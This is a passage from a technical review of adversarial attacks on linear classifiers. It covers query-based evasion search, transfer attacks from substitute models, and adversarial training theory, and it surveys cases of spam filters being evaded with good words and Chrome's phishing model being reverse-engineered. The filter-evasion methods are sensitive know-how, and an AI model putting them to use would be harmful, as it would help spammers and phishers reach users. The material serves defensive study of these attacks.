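For the three-feature model, suppose that changes to each feature count equally and the attacker knows that the smallest total change that gets the input accepted is between 0.1 and 2.5. They first try 0.5, the geometric mean of these limits. The model flags all six inputs made by raising or lowering one feature by 0.5, so the minimum is above 0.5. They next try 1.12, and the model accepts the input with the first feature lowered by that amount. After six rounds the attacker has found a change of 0.676 that works, compared with a true minimum of 0.667. They know that no smaller change to the other two features would work, but they haven't measured either feature's weight.

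The number of queries is proportional to the number of features times the number of rounds. Nelson and colleagues reduce the second factor to its square root by searching deeply along one feature before checking the rest. They also prove that no method can always succeed with fewer queries than there are features.

Direct search matters most for classifiers with curved boundaries, which may take exponentially many queries to reconstruct. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues state in *Classifier Evasion* that reconstructing the boundary of a linear classifier is no harder than evading it. An attacker may then prefer to learn the weights, which stay useful if the penalties for changing each feature change or if the limit is on the ℓ2 norm. Direct search works well when changes are measured by the ℓ1 norm because it only has to try raising and lowering each feature. Under an ℓ2 limit, it can take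 exponentially many directions.

In *Evasion Attack of Multi-Class Linear Classifiers*, Xiao, Stibor and Eckert extend the search to models with several classes. They prove that when all features are equally hard to change and their limits don't block the change, the easiest way to leave the current class is to change only one feature. Reaching a particular class may require changing more, as in the earlier example with classes A, B and C, where moving an input from A to C meant changing two features. They therefore search along each feature in turn, keep the easiest disguise found for every class, and start again from those disguises.

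In two experiments, the attacker had 10,000 queries. One attack disguised advertisements as posts from 19 other newsgroups, against a classifier with 61,188 word-count features. The edits were on average 79% larger than the minimum needed, even though the attacker had too few queries to test each word once. The other attack disguised photographs of one woman as nine other people, using 100 features extracted from each image, and its edits were on average 51% larger than the minimum. These results fall well short of the near-optimal guarantees for two classes, but they are good enough for an attacker who can tolerate a somewhat larger edit.

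### When the attacker cannot query the model

An attacker who can't see the model's outputs can collect similar data, train a substitute model and design the attack against that. The attacker has to push the input some distance past the substitute's decision boundary, because the real model's boundary may lie further away. Gubri (2018) calculates this distance in *Adversarial Perturbation Intensity Achieving Chosen Intra-Technique Transferability Level for Logistic Regression*.

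If many people trained logistic regression on separate large samples from the same source, their weights would differ, roughly following a normal distribution. When training uses no regularisation, statistical theory gives the spread of this distribution as the covariance matrix

V = (XᵀDX)⁻¹,

where X is the table of training features, with a column of ones for the intercept, and D is a diagonal matrix containing p(1 − p) for each training example. The defender's score for any given input is then also roughly normal. Its variance is zᵀVz, where z is the input with a 1 added for the intercept. Gubri takes the mean score and V from the substitute model.

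Let δ be the change that brings an input x to the substitute model's decision boundary. The attacker sends x + λδ, choosing the strength λ so that the defender's score falls on the wrong side of zero with the desired probability. This λ is a solution of a quadratic equation.

Suppose the substitute has the weights and intercept of the three-feature model, and each of these four numbers has an independent standard error of 0.3. For the input (1, 0.5, 1), the ℓ2 attack needs these strengths:

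| Intended chance of success | Strength λ |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 1.31 |
| 95% | 1.40 |
| 99% | 1.56 |

The method overestimates the attack's success rate because it treats the substitute's weights as the centre of the distribution. The substitute is also trained on a sample, so its weights have errors too. If both sides have independent samples of the same size, the variance of the difference between their weights is twice V. An attack intended to succeed 90% of the time would then succeed about 82% of the time, and actually reaching 90% would require a strength of 1.44. Gubri computes strengths for two datasets but doesn't test the attacks on separately trained defenders, so the experiments couldn't have revealed the overestimate.

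An attacker who can't see the weights benefits from knowing how the defender trained the model, because the training method can greatly change how strong an attack must be. Gubri fitted a spam dataset with three procedures, and each resulting model was about 93% accurate on new messages. For one message, the strength needed for a 95% chance of success was 12.06 with the first procedure, 1.33 with the second and 1.28 with the third. Most of the difference came from a single weight, which was −48.08 in the first model and −3.07 in the second. Such a gap usually means the data hardly constrain the weight, for instance because a word appears almost only in legitimate mail.

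The required strength also varied between inputs, so multiplying every change by the same factor makes some changes larger than necessary and leaves others too small to work. Very strong regularisation helped the attacker because it made the weights vary less from one training sample to another. A defender who regularises to keep the boundary far from the data may therefore make the model easier to guess.

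The calculation assumes that both sides have large samples from the same source and that the attacker knows the features and all the training settings. It also requires inverting a matrix with one row per feature, which is impractical for models as large as the Hotmail filters.

### Query limits and randomised answers

Limiting the number of queries does little to protect a model that returns probabilities, because ordinary customers may need more than the 41 queries that Tramèr and colleagues used on average. A limit is more useful when the model returns only a class. Tramèr and colleagues found that without the probabilities, attacks on multi-class models and neural networks needed up to 100 times more queries, although the copies still matched the originals on more than 99% of inputs. Nelson and colleagues point out that large numbers of queries also arouse suspicion, but that attackers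 can spread them over many accounts. If each account could send 100 test messages a day, a 10,000-query attack would take 100 days from one account, or one day from 100 accounts.

Another defence is to make the answers partly random. In *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, Vorobeychik and Li (2014) begin by showing why a fixed classifier is hard to keep secret. If the defender's learning algorithm can efficiently find a good classifier from examples, an attacker can run the same algorithm on the defender's answers and get a close copy.

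They then study a defender who has two classifiers and picks one at random for each input. Suppose two spam filters disagree on 10% of messages and the defender tosses a coin to choose between them. The attacker's best single copy differs from the defender's answer on 5% of messages, because it can match only one filter when the two disagree. If the defender used one filter 90% of the time, the attacker would copy that one and differ on only 1% of messages.

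For targeted attacks, where the attacker crafts a particular input to get past one of the filters, the best policy is always to use both equally often. The attack is certain to succeed if the defender happens to use the filter it was designed for. If the defender uses the other one, the attack still succeeds unless the two disagree. With disagreement on a fraction D of inputs, the attacker's chance of success is

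½ + ½(1 − D) = 1 − D/2.

In the example, randomising lowers this chance only from 100% to 95%. The benefit can't be large when both filters are accurate, because two filters that are each wrong on 5% of messages can disagree on at most 10%. In experiments on the Enron emails, a public collection of company messages, the benefit shrank as the defender trained both filters on more data and they became more alike.

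The best policy against indiscriminate attacks, which affect many inputs without much selection, is usually to use the more accurate classifier every time. Randomising would mean using the worse one for half the inputs, with little benefit. The main exception is when the more accurate classifier is also sufficiently easier to attack. In most of Vorobeychik and Li's models, the best policy jumps from equal use of both classifiers to no randomisation as the better classifier's advantage grows, rather than shifting gradually as they had expected. They regard most spam as closer to an indiscriminate attack, and deceptive emails written for a particular victim as closer to a targeted one.

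Even the small gain against targeted attacks exists only if the attacker gets one attempt. Suppose a message gets past one filter but not the other, and the defender tosses a coin for each message to choose the filter. A spammer who sends the message five times has a 97% chance of getting at least one copy through. Vorobeychik and Li also assume that the attacker tries to evade only one of the filters, and acknowledge that an input which fools both will always succeed. If both filters are linear and the attacker has recovered their weights, the attacker can find the smallest change that fools both by solving a small optimisation problem with one constraint for each filter.

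## What happens when a linear model is trained against the attack?

If a defender can estimate how much an attacker could change each input, they can prepare for the attack during training. Adversarial training chooses the weights with the lowest average loss after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every training example, whereas ordinary training uses the examples unchanged. For a linear model, the worst-case loss has a formula, so the defender can minimise it without constructing any attacks. A defender training a neural network must search for the worst changes again at each step, and usually finds only approximate ones.

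### The two objectives

In logistic regression the attacker can lower every margin by ε‖w‖*, so adversarial training minimises the average over the training examples of

ln(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖*)).

In linear regression it minimises the average of

(|y − w·x − b| + ε‖w‖*)².

The attacker lowers the margin in both classes, so the label doesn't multiply ε‖w‖*. Goodfellow and colleagues printed the logistic formula with the label outside the bracket, as y(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x − b). This formula is right for y = +1, but for y = −1 it makes the attack raise the margin. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) places the label correctly.

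Both objectives are convex, so any set of weights that no small adjustment can improve is the best overall. For any fixed change to each input, the loss on the changed inputs is an ordinary logistic or squared loss, which is convex in the weights. The worst-case loss is the maximum of these losses over all allowed changes, and both a maximum and an average of convex functions are convex.

The norm that limits the attack determines how training penalises the weights. An ℓ∞ budget penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which tends to set many of them to exactly zero. An ℓ2 budget shrinks all the weights together. An ℓ1 budget penalises only the largest weight, which encourages the model to spread its weights evenly. Researchers have also tried spreading weights evenly in malware detection.

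### A penalty inside the loss

Ridge regression and the Lasso add a penalty to the average loss, and the size of that penalty depends only on the weights. In adversarial training, the penalty is inside each example's loss, so its effect also depends on how well the model fits that example. The table shows this for logistic regression with ε‖w‖* = 0.6.

| Margin | Ordinary loss | Worst-case loss | Increase |
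|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.220 | 0.093 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 1.037 | 0.344 |
| −2 | 2.127 | 2.672 | 0.545 |

The penalty nearly vanishes for an example that the model classifies confidently, and approaches the full 0.6 for one that it gets badly wrong.

Adversarial training doesn't always keep the weights small. Suppose some set of weights classifies every training example correctly even after the worst change. Doubling those weights and the intercept doubles every worst-case margin, so the loss falls, and it keeps falling as they are scaled up further. In this case, adversarial training affects the direction of the weights but doesn't limit their size, whereas a ridge penalty would.

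In linear regression, the penalty never disappears completely. The objective calculated earlier is the mean squared error, plus 2ε‖w‖* times the mean absolute error, plus (ε‖w‖*)². The last term remains even if the model fits every example perfectly, and the middle term makes the penalty stronger when the errors are large.

### Likeness to the Lasso and ridge regression

*Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön, 2022) compares adversarial training with the Lasso and ridge regression on records of 442 diabetes patients. The ten features were age, sex, body mass index, average blood pressure and six blood measurements, and the outcome was a measure of how far the disease had progressed a year later. The paper plots how the weights change as the strength of each method increases.

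Training against an ℓ∞ attack gave almost the same sequence of weights as the Lasso, with features dropping out one after another. Training against an ℓ2 attack resembled ridge regression, except that all ten weights became exactly zero at an ε of about 0.32, while ridge regression shrank them slowly towards zero without reaching it.

In 2023, Ribeiro and colleagues explained the likeness for data with positive outcomes, features that each average zero, and a model without an intercept. If the weights are small enough, every prediction is below the true outcome, so every error is positive. The predictions average zero because the features do, and the mean absolute error is therefore just the average outcome, ȳ, whatever the weights. The objective becomes

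mean squared error + 2ε‖w‖*ȳ + (ε‖w‖*)².

This depends only on the mean squared error and the norm of the weights, and it rises with the norm. Minimising it gives the same weights as minimising the squared error subject to some limit on the norm, which is the Lasso for an ℓ∞ attack and ridge regression for an ℓ2 attack. Training against an ℓ2 attack can make the weights exactly zero because its penalty includes the norm itself, whereas the ridge penalty contains only the square, which is negligible for very small weights.

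Most regression models have an intercept, so their errors have both signs and the exact argument fails. Ribeiro and colleagues show that the similarity still holds approximately if the features are distributed symmetrically around zero.

In adversarial training, ε sets the size of the attack, whereas the Lasso's λ sets the strength of a penalty, and no general formula converts one into the other. A defender who already uses the Lasso can instead fit it at many values of λ, use the worst-case error formula to evaluate each model at the chosen ε, and keep the model with the lowest error.

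### Budgets that change nothing and budgets that change everything

A linear model with more features than training examples can usually fit every example perfectly. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that adversarial training then behaves differently from the Lasso and ridge regression at small attack budgets. Up to a threshold, it gives the perfect fit with the smallest dual norm, and changing the budget doesn't change the weights.

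Suppose the model has no intercept and is trained on two examples, with inputs (1, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) and outcomes 2 and 1. The perfect fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm is w = (2, 1, 0). Training against an ℓ∞ attack gives the following weights.

| Budget ε | Weights |
|---|---|
| Any value below 0.5 | (2, 1, 0) |
| 0.51 | (0.94, 0, 0) |
| 0.6 | (0.38, 0, 0) |
| 0.667 or more | (0, 0, 0) |

At a budget of exactly 0.5, every set of weights on the line from (2, 1, 0) to (1, 0, 0) is equally good. The Lasso moves gradually along the same line as λ, the multiplier on the ℓ1 norm, increases. With the squared errors averaged, it gives (1.9, 0.9, 0) at λ = 0.1 and (1.5, 0.5, 0) at λ = 0.5. It reaches the perfect fit only in the limit as λ falls to zero.

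The lower threshold comes from weighing one error against all the others. Let αᵢ be the rate at which the smallest possible norm falls as the model is allowed to miss example i. Missing it by a small amount t adds t to one worst-case error, but also lowers all n worst-case errors by εαᵢt. The miss is worthwhile only if nεαᵢ is greater than 1, so a perfect fit remains optimal as long as

ε ≤ 1/(n × largest |αᵢ|).

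The αᵢ are the numbers that maximise Σαᵢyᵢ while keeping Σαᵢxᵢ at or below 1 in the attacker's norm. In the example, both αᵢ are 1 and n is 2, which gives a threshold of 0.5. The 2022 paper used a simpler limit, the smallest non-zero feature value in the training data. This limit can be too high. If the third feature were zero in both examples, the true threshold would still be 0.5, but the simpler limit would be 1.

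The upper threshold is the budget at which the model gives up on the features. Starting from zero weights, putting a small weight t on feature j lowers the sum of squared errors by 2t|Σxᵢⱼyᵢ| if t has the right sign. But it also gives the attacker something to exploit, which adds 2tεΣ|yᵢ|. Zero weights are therefore optimal under an ℓ∞ attack exactly when

ε ≥ (largest |Σxᵢⱼyᵢ| over the features) / Σ|yᵢ|.

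In the example this is 2/3. For other attacks, the numerator is the size of the vector Σyᵢxᵢ in the attacker's norm.

The same calculation works for logistic regression when the two classes are equally common. Each yᵢ is +1 or −1, so the threshold is half the distance between the class averages, measured in the attacker's norm. This threshold equals the limit given earlier on the average distance to an accurate linear classifier's boundary. Once the attacker's budget reaches the threshold, adversarial training produces a model that gives every example a probability of one half.

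Even a tiny training budget can be useful below the lower threshold. Earlier simulations showed that the perfect fit with the smallest ℓ2 norm can remain vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks as features are added. Training against an ℓ∞ attack with any budget below the threshold instead selects the perfect fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm, which is the least vulnerable of all the perfect fits to these attacks. Raising the budget without passing the threshold gives no extra protection.

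A model that fits its training data perfectly may still predict poorly on new data. Ribeiro and colleagues predicted a trait of wheat plants from genetic markers. With 1,000 markers, the Lasso and ℓ∞ adversarial training, each at its best setting, both predicted clearly better than the perfect fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm. The gap nearly closed as they added markers. In their experiments, the training budget that gave the lowest error under attack was not always equal to the attack's budget, so a defender should tune the training budget.

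### Choosing the budget without knowing the noise

Some people use adversarial training to improve ordinary predictions, with no attacker in mind. Its advantage over the Lasso is that the right attack size to train against doesn't depend on how noisy the outcomes are.

Suppose each outcome is a true weighted sum plus noise eᵢ. Ribeiro and colleagues prove a limit on the prediction error of ℓ∞ adversarial training whenever

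ε > 3 × (largest |Σxᵢⱼeᵢ| over the features) / Σ|eᵢ|.

The right-hand side is three times the upper threshold, with noise in place of the outcomes. That threshold is the budget at which training on the noise alone would give zero weights. If the noise doubles, the numerator and the denominator both double, so the required budget stays the same.

The corresponding condition for the Lasso divides by the number of examples instead of Σ|eᵢ|, so the Lasso penalty must double when the noise doubles. Adversarial training adjusts for the noise automatically because the middle term of its objective multiplies the norm of the weights by the mean absolute error.

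For normally distributed noise, a suitable ε is proportional to M√(ln d / n), where M is the largest feature value, d the number of features and n the number of examples. The noise is unknown in practice, so Ribeiro and colleagues replaced it with random numbers in the formula. On the wheat data, the resulting model did about as well as a Lasso whose penalty they chose by cross-validation (testing many values on held-out data).

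This rule is unsuitable for defence. It cuts the training budget to a tenth when there is a hundred times as much data, but giving a spam filter more training data doesn't make spammers less capable. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025) point out in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* that the training budget can shrink as data accumulate only when the aim is better ordinary prediction rather than protection against a fixed attacker.

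### When the examples share a budget

Researchers in statistics and optimisation had linked robustness to regularisation before adversarial training became popular. In 2008, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor studied linear regression when the whole table of features may contain errors. They limited the errors one column at a time, so that the changes to a feature across all the examples had a bounded ℓ2 length. Minimising the worst-case error then gives the square-root Lasso, which minimises

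√(mean squared error) + λ‖w‖₁.

Adversarial training instead gives each example, or row of the table, its own budget for changes. This assumption is more natural for email, since one spammer's edits don't use up another's budget.

Distributionally robust optimisation covers both cases. It chooses the weights with the lowest worst-case loss over all datasets within some distance of the training data. The usual distance is the p-Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the examples must move to turn one dataset into the other. It is the p-th root of the average p-th power of the distances moved, when the examples are rearranged to make that average as small as possible.

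Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, define the cost of moving an example from (x, y) to (x′, y′) as

‖x′ − x‖ + ∞ × |y′ − y|,

where the second term is zero if the outcome stays the same. Changing an outcome by any amount costs infinitely much, so no dataset within a finite distance has different outcomes. This is a formal version of the assumption that an attacker can change only the inputs.

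They prove that, for p of at least 2, the worst-case error is the largest value of

average of (|residual of example i| + tᵢ‖w‖*)²,

where the attacker chooses a separate budget tᵢ for each example, subject to the average of tᵢᵖ being at most εᵖ. When p is infinite, no tᵢ may exceed ε, which is adversarial training. When p is 2, the attacker does best to make each tᵢ proportional to the residual, and the worst-case error becomes

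(√(mean squared error) + ε‖w‖*)².

With an ℓ∞ attack, minimising this gives the square-root Lasso.

Suppose four examples have absolute residuals of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, with ‖w‖* = 6 and ε = 0.1. The mean squared error before the attack is 0.75.

| p | Budgets for the four examples | Worst-case mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 0.058, 0.058, 0.058, 0.173 | 2.15 |

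The attacker does more damage when p is 2, because it can now move budget to the example with the largest error. For p below 2 the damage has no limit, because the attacker can move a tiny fraction of the data very far, and the squared error grows faster than the budget used.

Stefansson and colleagues treat every p from 2 upwards together, and acknowledge that other researchers had already proved the equivalences at p = 2 and p = ∞. They show that, for all of these methods, the budget can be set without knowing the noise, and that each method has an upper and a lower threshold. The square-root Lasso therefore also fits the training data perfectly over a range of penalties, unlike the ordinary Lasso. In simulations, as the sample grew, the prediction error on unaltered inputs fell at the same rate for p equal to 2, 3, 6 and infinity. These results give no reason to prefer one p for accuracy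 on such inputs, so a defender can choose it according to how attackers share their resources.

The choice may matter little under attack too. *Robust Linear Regression* (Scetbon and Dohmatob, 2023) proves that when prediction errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the simpler p = 2 formula exceeds the adversarial one by at most about 11%, so minimising it gives a model whose worst-case error is within about 11% of the best possible.

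### Training by gradient descent

Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. In logistic regression, the result depends on whether the training data are robustly separable, meaning that some linear model classifies every example correctly even after the worst allowed change to each input. If they are, the weights grow without limit while their direction converges.

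Feng and Paudice prove that for ℓ∞ attacks, this direction has the largest worst-case margin for a given ℓ2 norm of the weights. In one of their examples, the model has no intercept, the budget is 0.25, and the two inputs, (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), both belong to class +1.

| Training | Final direction | Smallest margin | Smallest margin after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (0.894, 0.447) | 0.559 | 0.224 |
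| Adversarial | (1, 0) | 0.500 | 0.250 |

The attacker can reduce the second feature of the first input to zero, so adversarial training produces a model that does not use that feature. This makes the model more robust but reduces its margin on unaltered inputs.

Earlier proofs of this required steps that become exponentially smaller as the number of features grows, which nobody uses in practice. Feng and Paudice's result holds for any constant step size, but convergence is very slow. The distance from the final direction after t steps shrinks in proportion to ln(ln t)/ln t, which is still 0.19 after a million steps. In the example above, the distance approaches that expression exactly.

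For any given dataset that is robustly separable, the loss after t steps eventually falls roughly in proportion to 1/t. But Feng and Paudice prove that no rate holds for all such datasets at once. For any number of steps T above a certain minimum, they construct a dataset on which the loss after T steps is still above a fixed constant, whatever the step size. If training continues indefinitely, the loss also rises infinitely often, whereas in ordinary logistic regression it eventually falls at every step.

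The dataset has a single example with one large feature and a huge number of features smaller than the attacker's budget. The best model ignores the small features. But the slope of the ℓ1 norm changes abruptly at zero, so training steps push the small weights back and forth across zero. Together, these small overshoots outweigh the progress on the large feature. For an attack budget of 1 and 100 training steps, the construction needs 1.6 billion features, so it shows a possible failure rather than a typical one. The results also assume robust separability, which real data often lack when attackers can make spam look like ordinary email.

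### Stopping early instead

An approach that takes less computation is to train in the ordinary way and stop before the weights reach their final values. Scetbon and Dohmatob studied this for linear regression with normally distributed features and unlimited data. If training stops at the best moment, the worst-case error under an ℓ2 attack is at most 1.69 times that of the best linear model. If training runs to the end, the error can be arbitrarily bad. Early stopping works because it keeps the weights small, much as a ridge penalty does.

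The guarantee fails when some features are much easier to change than others. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variance 1 and true weights of 0.1 and 1, and the attacker's changes must satisfy 0.01δ₁² + 100δ₂² ≤ 1. The attacker can change the first feature by up to 10 but the second by only 0.1. A good defence drops the first feature, which adds little to the predictions, and has a worst-case mean squared error of 0.036. Gradient descent from zero keeps the weights in a ratio of 1 to 10, so it never reaches that model. Its lowest worst-case error at any stopping time is 0.91, about 25 times as high. These figures leave out noise in the outcomes. Scetbon and Dohmatob restore the guarantee by rescaling the features before training to match how easily the attacker can change each one.

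They turn to such methods partly because they mistakenly describe the worst-case error as non-convex and therefore hard to minimise. The product of two norms in their formula is not convex by itself, but the whole expression is an average of maxima of convex functions. It is therefore convex, for the reason given earlier, and a defender can minimise it directly.

### Faster solvers

General-purpose software for convex problems can solve both objectives, and Ribeiro and colleagues used it in their 2022 and 2023 experiments. It becomes slow when there are many features or examples. In 2025 they published a faster method for linear regression, which replaces the problem with a series of ridge regressions. It relies on the identity

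(|r| + a)² = smallest value of r²/η + a²/(1 − η) for η between 0 and 1,

where r is the residual and a is ε‖w‖*. The smallest value occurs at η = |r|/(|r| + a). For the earlier regression example, with a residual of 0.5 and a = 0.6, η is 0.4545 and the two terms are 0.55 and 0.66, which add up to the worst-case squared error of 1.21.

With each example's η fixed, the objective is a weighted sum of squared residuals plus a multiple of ‖w‖*². For an ℓ2 attack, this is a ridge regression, which standard software solves quickly. The algorithm alternates between solving this problem and updating η from the new residuals, and usually needs only a few rounds. Examples the model already fits well get more weight in the next round because their η is smaller. For an ℓ∞ attack, Stefansson and colleagues use a similar identity to replace the ℓ1 norm with a separate ridge penalty on each feature. On large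 samples, their version was faster than the other solver they tried.

In their kernel paper, Ribeiro and colleagues extend the method to curved relationships. A kernel method is a linear model applied to a long, possibly infinite, list of features computed from the input. They let the attacker change these features directly, and the worst-case formula still holds. Real attackers can change only the input, so the formula overestimates the harm they can do, but a low worst-case error guarantees a low error under the real attack.

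### Attackers with goals of their own

Adversarial training assumes that the attacker sees the finished weights and wants to make the loss as large as possible. Many attackers want something else, such as a particular prediction, and stop when further edits aren't worth making. Prediction games account for this by giving the learner and the attacker separate aims. The learner moves first and chooses a model with the attacker's reply in mind, as the lender does in strategic classification.

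Tong, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Regression with Multiple Learners*, add that an attacker often faces many models at once, as when a spammer sends the same message to customers of several email providers. In their game, the attacker sees every learner's weights and makes one change to each input. The attacker tries to bring every prediction close to a target z, with a penalty of λ times the squared ℓ2 length of the change.

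If all n learners use the same weights and no intercept, the best reply moves the prediction a fraction

n‖w‖₂² / (λ + n‖w‖₂²)

of the way to the target. For the earlier weights (3, −2, 1), ‖w‖₂² is 14. If λ is also 14, the attacker moves the prediction half way when there is one learner and three quarters of the way when there are three, because the same edit now pays off three times. A single learner who halved its weights would reduce the movement to a fifth of the way.

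The exact game is too complicated to solve, so Tong and colleagues replace each learner's cost with a simpler upper bound. The simplified game has exactly one equilibrium, meaning a set of models that no learner would want to change alone. All the learners use the same weights there, and those weights minimise

sum of squared errors + (β(n + 1)/(2λ²)) × ‖z − y‖₂² × ‖w‖₂⁴,

where β is the probability that an input has been attacked, and ‖z − y‖₂² adds up the squared gaps between the attacker's targets and the true outcomes. The defence is again a penalty on the weights, although here it is outside the loss. It grows when attacks are more common, edits are cheaper or the attacker's targets are further from the truth.

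Tong and colleagues report that these models were much more robust in their experiments than ordinary regularised regression. Using the formula requires knowing β, λ and the attacker's targets, which would be hard to find out about a spammer. The equilibrium is also for the simplified game, and the best models for the original game may differ.

The penalty also grows with the number of learners, but more slowly than would be best for them as a group. In the simplified game, learners acting separately apply a factor of (n + 1)/2, whereas learners who agreed on one set of weights to minimise their shared cost would apply a factor of n. With nine learners, these factors are 5 and 9. Smaller weights at one learner make an attack less rewarding and so protect the others, but a learner that considers only its own errors has no reason to count that benefit.

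## How have attacks and defences fared on spam, phishing and malware filters?

Spammers, phishers and malware writers edit their messages, pages and programs to get past filters. Most researchers train their own filters to study these attacks, so their results depend on how closely those filters resemble the ones in use. The main exception is a study of the phishing filter that Google shipped in Chrome.

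### Spam filtering as a game

Dalvi and colleagues tested their game between spammer and filter on naive Bayes filters that they trained themselves. One of their two datasets, Ling-Spam, contains 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The spammer knew the filter completely and would make changes totalling up to 20 units to disguise each message. In separate tests, the spammer could add words at 1 unit each, add words at 0.1 units per character, or replace words with synonyms at 1 unit each.

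Blocking a legitimate message usually does more harm than letting spam through. Dalvi and colleagues therefore gave the filter 1 point for each correct decision, −1 for each missed spam message and, in the mildest version, −10 for each legitimate message it blocked. With these values, the filter should block a message only if it is more than 5.5 times as likely to be spam as legitimate. The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages got through.

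| Spammer's edits | Ordinary filter | Filter that expects the edits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not tested |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The second filter works out which spam messages the spammer would turn into the message it has received, and adds up their probabilities:

P(x′ arrives | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over every x that the spammer would send as x′.

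Suppose spam and legitimate mail are equally common, and one particular message makes up 0.2% of legitimate mail but only 0.01% of unaltered spam. Naive Bayes lets it through. If spammers also find it easiest to disguise another 3% of spam as this message, it makes up 3.01% of the spam that arrives. The second filter then blocks it, because that is 15 times its share of legitimate mail. This filter is no longer linear, because its decision depends on which disguises are easiest as well as on the weighted sum.

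This defence works only if the spammer behaves as predicted. When the filter expects the spammer to disguise a message, the formula gives the undisguised version no chance of being spam. In the word-adding test, the spammer could disguise every message that the ordinary filter caught, so by the formula, a spammer who sent those originals unaltered would get them all through. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek also object that the spammer in this game knows nothing about how the defender has adjusted the filter.

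Dalvi and colleagues then continued the game for several rounds. In each, the spammer learned a new naive Bayes model from the filter's latest decisions and disguised spam to fool it. The filter designed to account for these edits did better than naive Bayes in every round, but its performance kept alternating between two levels. When spammers overuse a word, it stops being a sign of legitimate mail, so they abandon it. Once it disappears from spam, it becomes a sign of legitimate mail again.

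### Adding innocent words

In a good-word attack, the spammer leaves the advertisement unchanged and adds words typical of legitimate email. Lowd and Meek tested this on a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy (logistic regression) filter, which they trained on the 500,000 Hotmail messages described earlier.

Lowd and Meek set both filters to block 10% of legitimate messages, partly because users had mislabelled some of the mail. At that setting, logistic regression missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes. A real provider would want to block far less legitimate mail, but that would make the attack easier, because a more lenient threshold leaves spam closer to the boundary. When they briefly tried a rate of 5%, the filters were more vulnerable.

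To compare the two filters, they rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose weights total −1 therefore gets half of the blocked spam through. The most negative weight was −0.13 in the naive Bayes filter and −0.63 in the logistic regression filter, so eight features with that weight would be enough against naive Bayes, and two against logistic regression.

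A spammer who can't query the filter has to guess which words help. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, which Lowd and Meek attribute to many spammers already padding their messages with random words. The most common words in ordinary English helped, but a spammer needed between 845 and 2,110 of them to get spam past the filter. Words that are far more common in ordinary English than in spam worked much better. When chosen using word counts from Reuters news articles, 112 were needed against naive Bayes and 735 against logistic regression. With counts from USENET, an early network of discussion groups, the numbers were 257 and 149 respectively.

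A spammer who can send test messages does better. The spammer finds a message that the filter barely blocks, then adds dictionary words one at a time to see which ones get it through. With more queries, the spammer can also learn which of these words have the largest weights. The table compares the best result for each approach.

| Method | Words needed, naive Bayes | Queries | Words needed, logistic regression | Queries |
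|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess from word counts | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Use the first good words found | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Search for the best words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

Logistic regression was slightly harder to evade by guessing but much easier after queries. A few large weights help spammers little until they find out which words have them. Spammers can reuse one list of words for many messages, which makes the queries less of an obstacle. Lowd and Meek think sending 100,000 test messages would be worthwhile to get 10 million through, but that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

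When Lowd and Meek strengthened logistic regression's ridge regularisation tenfold, spammers needed 60% to 100% more words to evade it, but it was still easier to evade than naive Bayes.

Lowd and Meek simulated spammers who added random words from a list of 1,000 "good" words, which make a message look legitimate, until each message got through or they had added 100 words. Logistic regression then let through more than 99% of the spam it had previously blocked, and naive Bayes let through 63% or 87%, depending on how the spammer had compiled the list. The only defence they found effective was frequent retraining. They added 5,000 messages to the training data, with the spam altered in the same way, and duplicated them to give them extra weight. On a separate set of attacked messages, both retrained filters blocked within 1.4% of the amount of spam they had blocked before the attack.

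This shows that retraining makes an old list useless, but the simulated spammer didn't search for a new one after the filter changed. Lowd and Meek assume, and hope, that defenders can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. Dalvi and colleagues' repeated game suggests that words from an old list may also start to work again once spammers have stopped using them.

Real spammers also found ways to avoid the word features altogether. Biggio and Roli describe how, from 2005, spammers put their text inside attached images. No choice of weights could have prevented this, because the filters read only text and couldn't analyse the images. Defenders responded by recognising known spam images and by extracting the text with character-recognition software. Spammers then added random noise to the images to make the text harder to extract, and defenders turned to classifiers that used visual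 features.

### The phishing filter in Chrome

A phishing page imitates a trusted website to steal passwords or other personal details. Chrome checks each page's address against lists of known dangerous sites, and in 2016 it also ran a classifier on the user's computer to catch new ones. *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (Liang, Su and colleagues, 2016) examined this classifier, which protected over a billion users.

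They confirmed that it was logistic regression. Its features described the page's address, its structure and the words on it. The model combined these in rules, each with its own weight, and a rule's value was the product of between one and four features:

score = W₁ + Σ Wᵢ × (product of the features in rule i).

The model had 2,130 rules, counting the intercept W₁ as the first. It is linear in the rules but not in the features. If a rule requires two features, removing either one sets the rule to zero, so the effect of an edit depends on what else is on the page. The best edit can therefore differ between pages, whereas in a plain linear model the same edit is best for every input.

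Google had encrypted the feature names, but every copy of Chrome contained the model, so an attacker could study it for as long as they liked. Liang and colleagues recovered all the weights and identified 815 of the 1,009 features. This gave them the full content of 1,807 rules, or 84.8%, including most of those with large weights. They partly recovered another 196 rules, and 127 remained unknown.

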